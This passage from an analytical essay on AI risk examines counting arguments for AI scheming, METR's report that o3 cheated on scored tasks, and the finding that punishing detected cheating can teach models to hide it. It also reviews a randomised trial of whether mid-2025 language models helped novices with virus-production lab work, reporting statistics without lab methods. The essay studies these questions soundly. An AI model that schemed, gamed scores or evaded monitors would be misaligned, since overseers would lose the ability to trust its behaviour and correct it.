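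Carlsmith welcomed the criticism and agreed that his argument isn't rigorous, but he didn't think the parody refuted it. Suppose all we know about Bob is that he ate at a restaurant in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. We can sensibly guess that he ate Chinese food. Suppose we then learn that he played golf last week, although the city has far more cinemas than golf courses. Counting venues would have misled us about his leisure, but that tells us little about where he ate. Similarly, the fact that networks learn to add shows that training favours some networks over others, but not whether it rules out schemers. A schemer doesn't fail on new data the way a badly generalising network does, because it pursues the same goal during training and afterwards.

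He also pointed out that some arguments for expecting scheming rely on more than counting goals. For instance, a system might pick up a goal early in training and only later become capable enough to see that scheming would serve it.

Other defenders proposed a better count, which weights each goal by how easily training could produce it. A critic answered that the conclusion would then depend on the weights, not on the number of goals. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, almost every guess about its bias is wrong, but 0.6 is a very good guess. The critic also described an AI system trained on a video game in which the coin it was supposed to collect was always at the right-hand edge. The system learned to go right and ignore the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training episodes was enough to fix this, although countless strange goals would also have fitted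 the new episodes.

One defender thought this example gave little evidence about scheming, because a simple game-playing system can't scheme, and a system capable of scheming would give the right answers in every training episode, whatever its goals. The defender accepted that deception takes more computation than honesty, since a deceiver has to track both the truth and its story, and that this makes scheming somewhat less likely.

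Both sides agreed that a real refutation of the arguments for scheming would lower the total risk. Carlsmith wrote that if those arguments were all bogus, it would be "super good news" and an important change to his overall probability of doom. This makes sense, because several parts of his six-premise argument become less likely if AI systems don't hide their goals. The risk of sudden takeover would fall the most, since it often involves a system that behaves well until it can win. The risk of gradual loss of control would fall less, because people can hand over decisions to honest machines, and the risk from misuse would hardly change.

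Between 2024 and 2026, researchers also reported language models that deceived people in tests, often in situations designed to encourage deception. These results show that current models can deceive, but not how often they would do so in ordinary use or whether they have any lasting goals of their own.

The cheating that METR found isn't scheming either. The models described their methods openly, and METR considered the behaviour relatively benign because it was easy to notice. Still, o3 cheated in 14 of 20 attempts when METR presented the task as helping scientists do research with real consequences. METR cautions that the model may have recognised the situation as artificial. People who tried METR's tasks were paid more for better scores, but METR knows of only one who cheated in a similar way.

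These results weaken the optimism in Belrose and Pope's essay more than they support the counting argument. The essay says training only has to produce systems that behave the right way in the situations they are likely to meet, and o3 sometimes misbehaved in such situations. But under the counting argument, a system could end up with almost any goal, and cheating for a high score is a much more specific failure. METR attributes the cheating to training, which reinforces whatever earns a high score. Somebody who rejected the counting argument in 2024 could therefore have become more worried about misaligned AI by 2025 while still rejecting it.

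A decline in visible cheating would be hard to interpret. METR warns that punishing a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating may teach it to cheat in ways the monitor can't detect, and reports that OpenAI has seen this in some cases. Suppose a schemer would pass a set of tests with probability 0.9 and an honest system with probability 0.99. Someone who starts with a credence of 0.10 that a model is scheming should lower it only to 0.092 if the model passes. Passing behavioural tests therefore does little to rule out scheming, though failing them can be strong evidence for it.

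### Help with biological weapons

An AI system with no bad goals can still be misused if it is useful to somebody who has them. By 2025, language models were outscoring experts on written biology tests. Early studies had found that the models gave people little extra help with dangerous tasks, but most of these studies covered planning and finding information, and hardly any took place in a laboratory.

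*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public experiment on this question. The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. The participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025, on tasks that represent the main stages of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the filters that normally block dangerous requests were off.

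Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the core tasks, as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%), a difference that was not statistically significant. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. During the study, people with models became less convinced that the models helped, while those without them became more convinced that the models would have helped.

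The trial could not have proved that AI doesn't help novices. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without the models and 40% with them, but far fewer people succeeded in either group. As a result, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

Suppose someone initially thought it equally likely that the models double the odds and that they have no effect. The probability of a non-significant result is 0.64 if the models double the odds and about 0.95 if they have no effect, so her credence in doubling should fall from 0.50 to 0.40. If she had instead been comparing tripling with no effect, her credence in tripling should fall from 0.50 to 0.22. These figures use only the fact that the result was not significant, not the further information in the data.

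Some of that information points towards a modest benefit. People with the models did better on four of the five tasks, most clearly on growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55% of those without them. Hong and colleagues also tracked 22 intermediate steps, and people with the models reached 21 of them more often. The researchers then pooled all the tasks and estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They devised this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it deserves less weight than the main result, but its upper limit suggests that a very large benefit from these models is unlikely.

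The trial is therefore reasonably good evidence that mid-2025 models did not transform what novices could do in eight weeks. It is much weaker evidence about people with scientific training, who can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question, about novices with more practice at using AI, or about models with specialised tools. Hong and colleagues warn against reading their results as an estimate of the worst case. They think policy has to adapt as new evidence comes in.

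Developers no longer apply that judgement to newer models, which they treat as able to help in their 2026 system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. A system card is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, and a developer may assume that a model can help because it can't rule that out. But the system cards don't contradict the trial, since they concern different models.

### "Not with this model" and "not at all"

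A trial of particular models can become outdated when a developer releases the next one, unlike a proof that no AI system can improve itself beyond some limit. Two of the three companies in the biology trial released new models before it finished, and Hong and colleagues published their results about six months later.

Suppose the trial persuades someone that there is only a 0.05 chance that mid-2025 models give novices dangerous help. If each new generation of models has a 0.15 chance of crossing that threshold when no earlier one has, the chance that some model has crossed it after four generations is 1 − 0.95 × 0.85⁴, or about 0.50. The trial's result would still hold for mid-2025 models, but 0.05 would be far too low an estimate of the risk by then.

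In the running example, misuse has a credence of 0.10. Suppose half of this comes from biological attacks, with 0.01 from attacks that use models no better than those of mid-2025 and 0.04 from attacks that use later ones. Suppose also, generously, that the trial completely rules out the first kind. The next table shows the effect on the total risk for a person who removes only that 0.01 and for one who treats the trial as a refutation of the whole biological route. Both then receive evidence that newer models can help with such attacks. This evidence is three times as likely if a biological catastrophe is coming as under any other possibility.

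| What the person takes the trial to rule out | Total before | Total after the trial | Total after the later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks with mid-2025 models | 0.50 | 0.495 | 0.533 |
| All biological attacks with AI | 0.50 | 0.474 | 0.474 |

The second person's initial error is small, about two percentage points. The later evidence makes it larger, because she has assigned the route a probability of zero and conditioning can't raise it. Her final estimate is about six points too low, and she has no reason to pay for safeguards against biological misuse.

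Safeguards also complicate the comparison, because the trial ran with the filters off and so measured what the models could do rather than what the companies would have let them do. If a newer model could help an attacker but its developer's filters reliably prevent this, the developer has blocked the route for that model but hasn't shown that the route is impossible. The danger would return if somebody removed the filters or built an equally capable model without them.

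Hong and colleagues also conclude from the biology trial that high scores on written tests may overestimate how useful a model is in a real laboratory. If the same is true of engineering or military work, that is a reason to expect other routes that depend on practical skill to take longer too. But this evidence also comes from beginners using mid-2025 models, so it supports a lower risk more strongly for the next few years than for the century.
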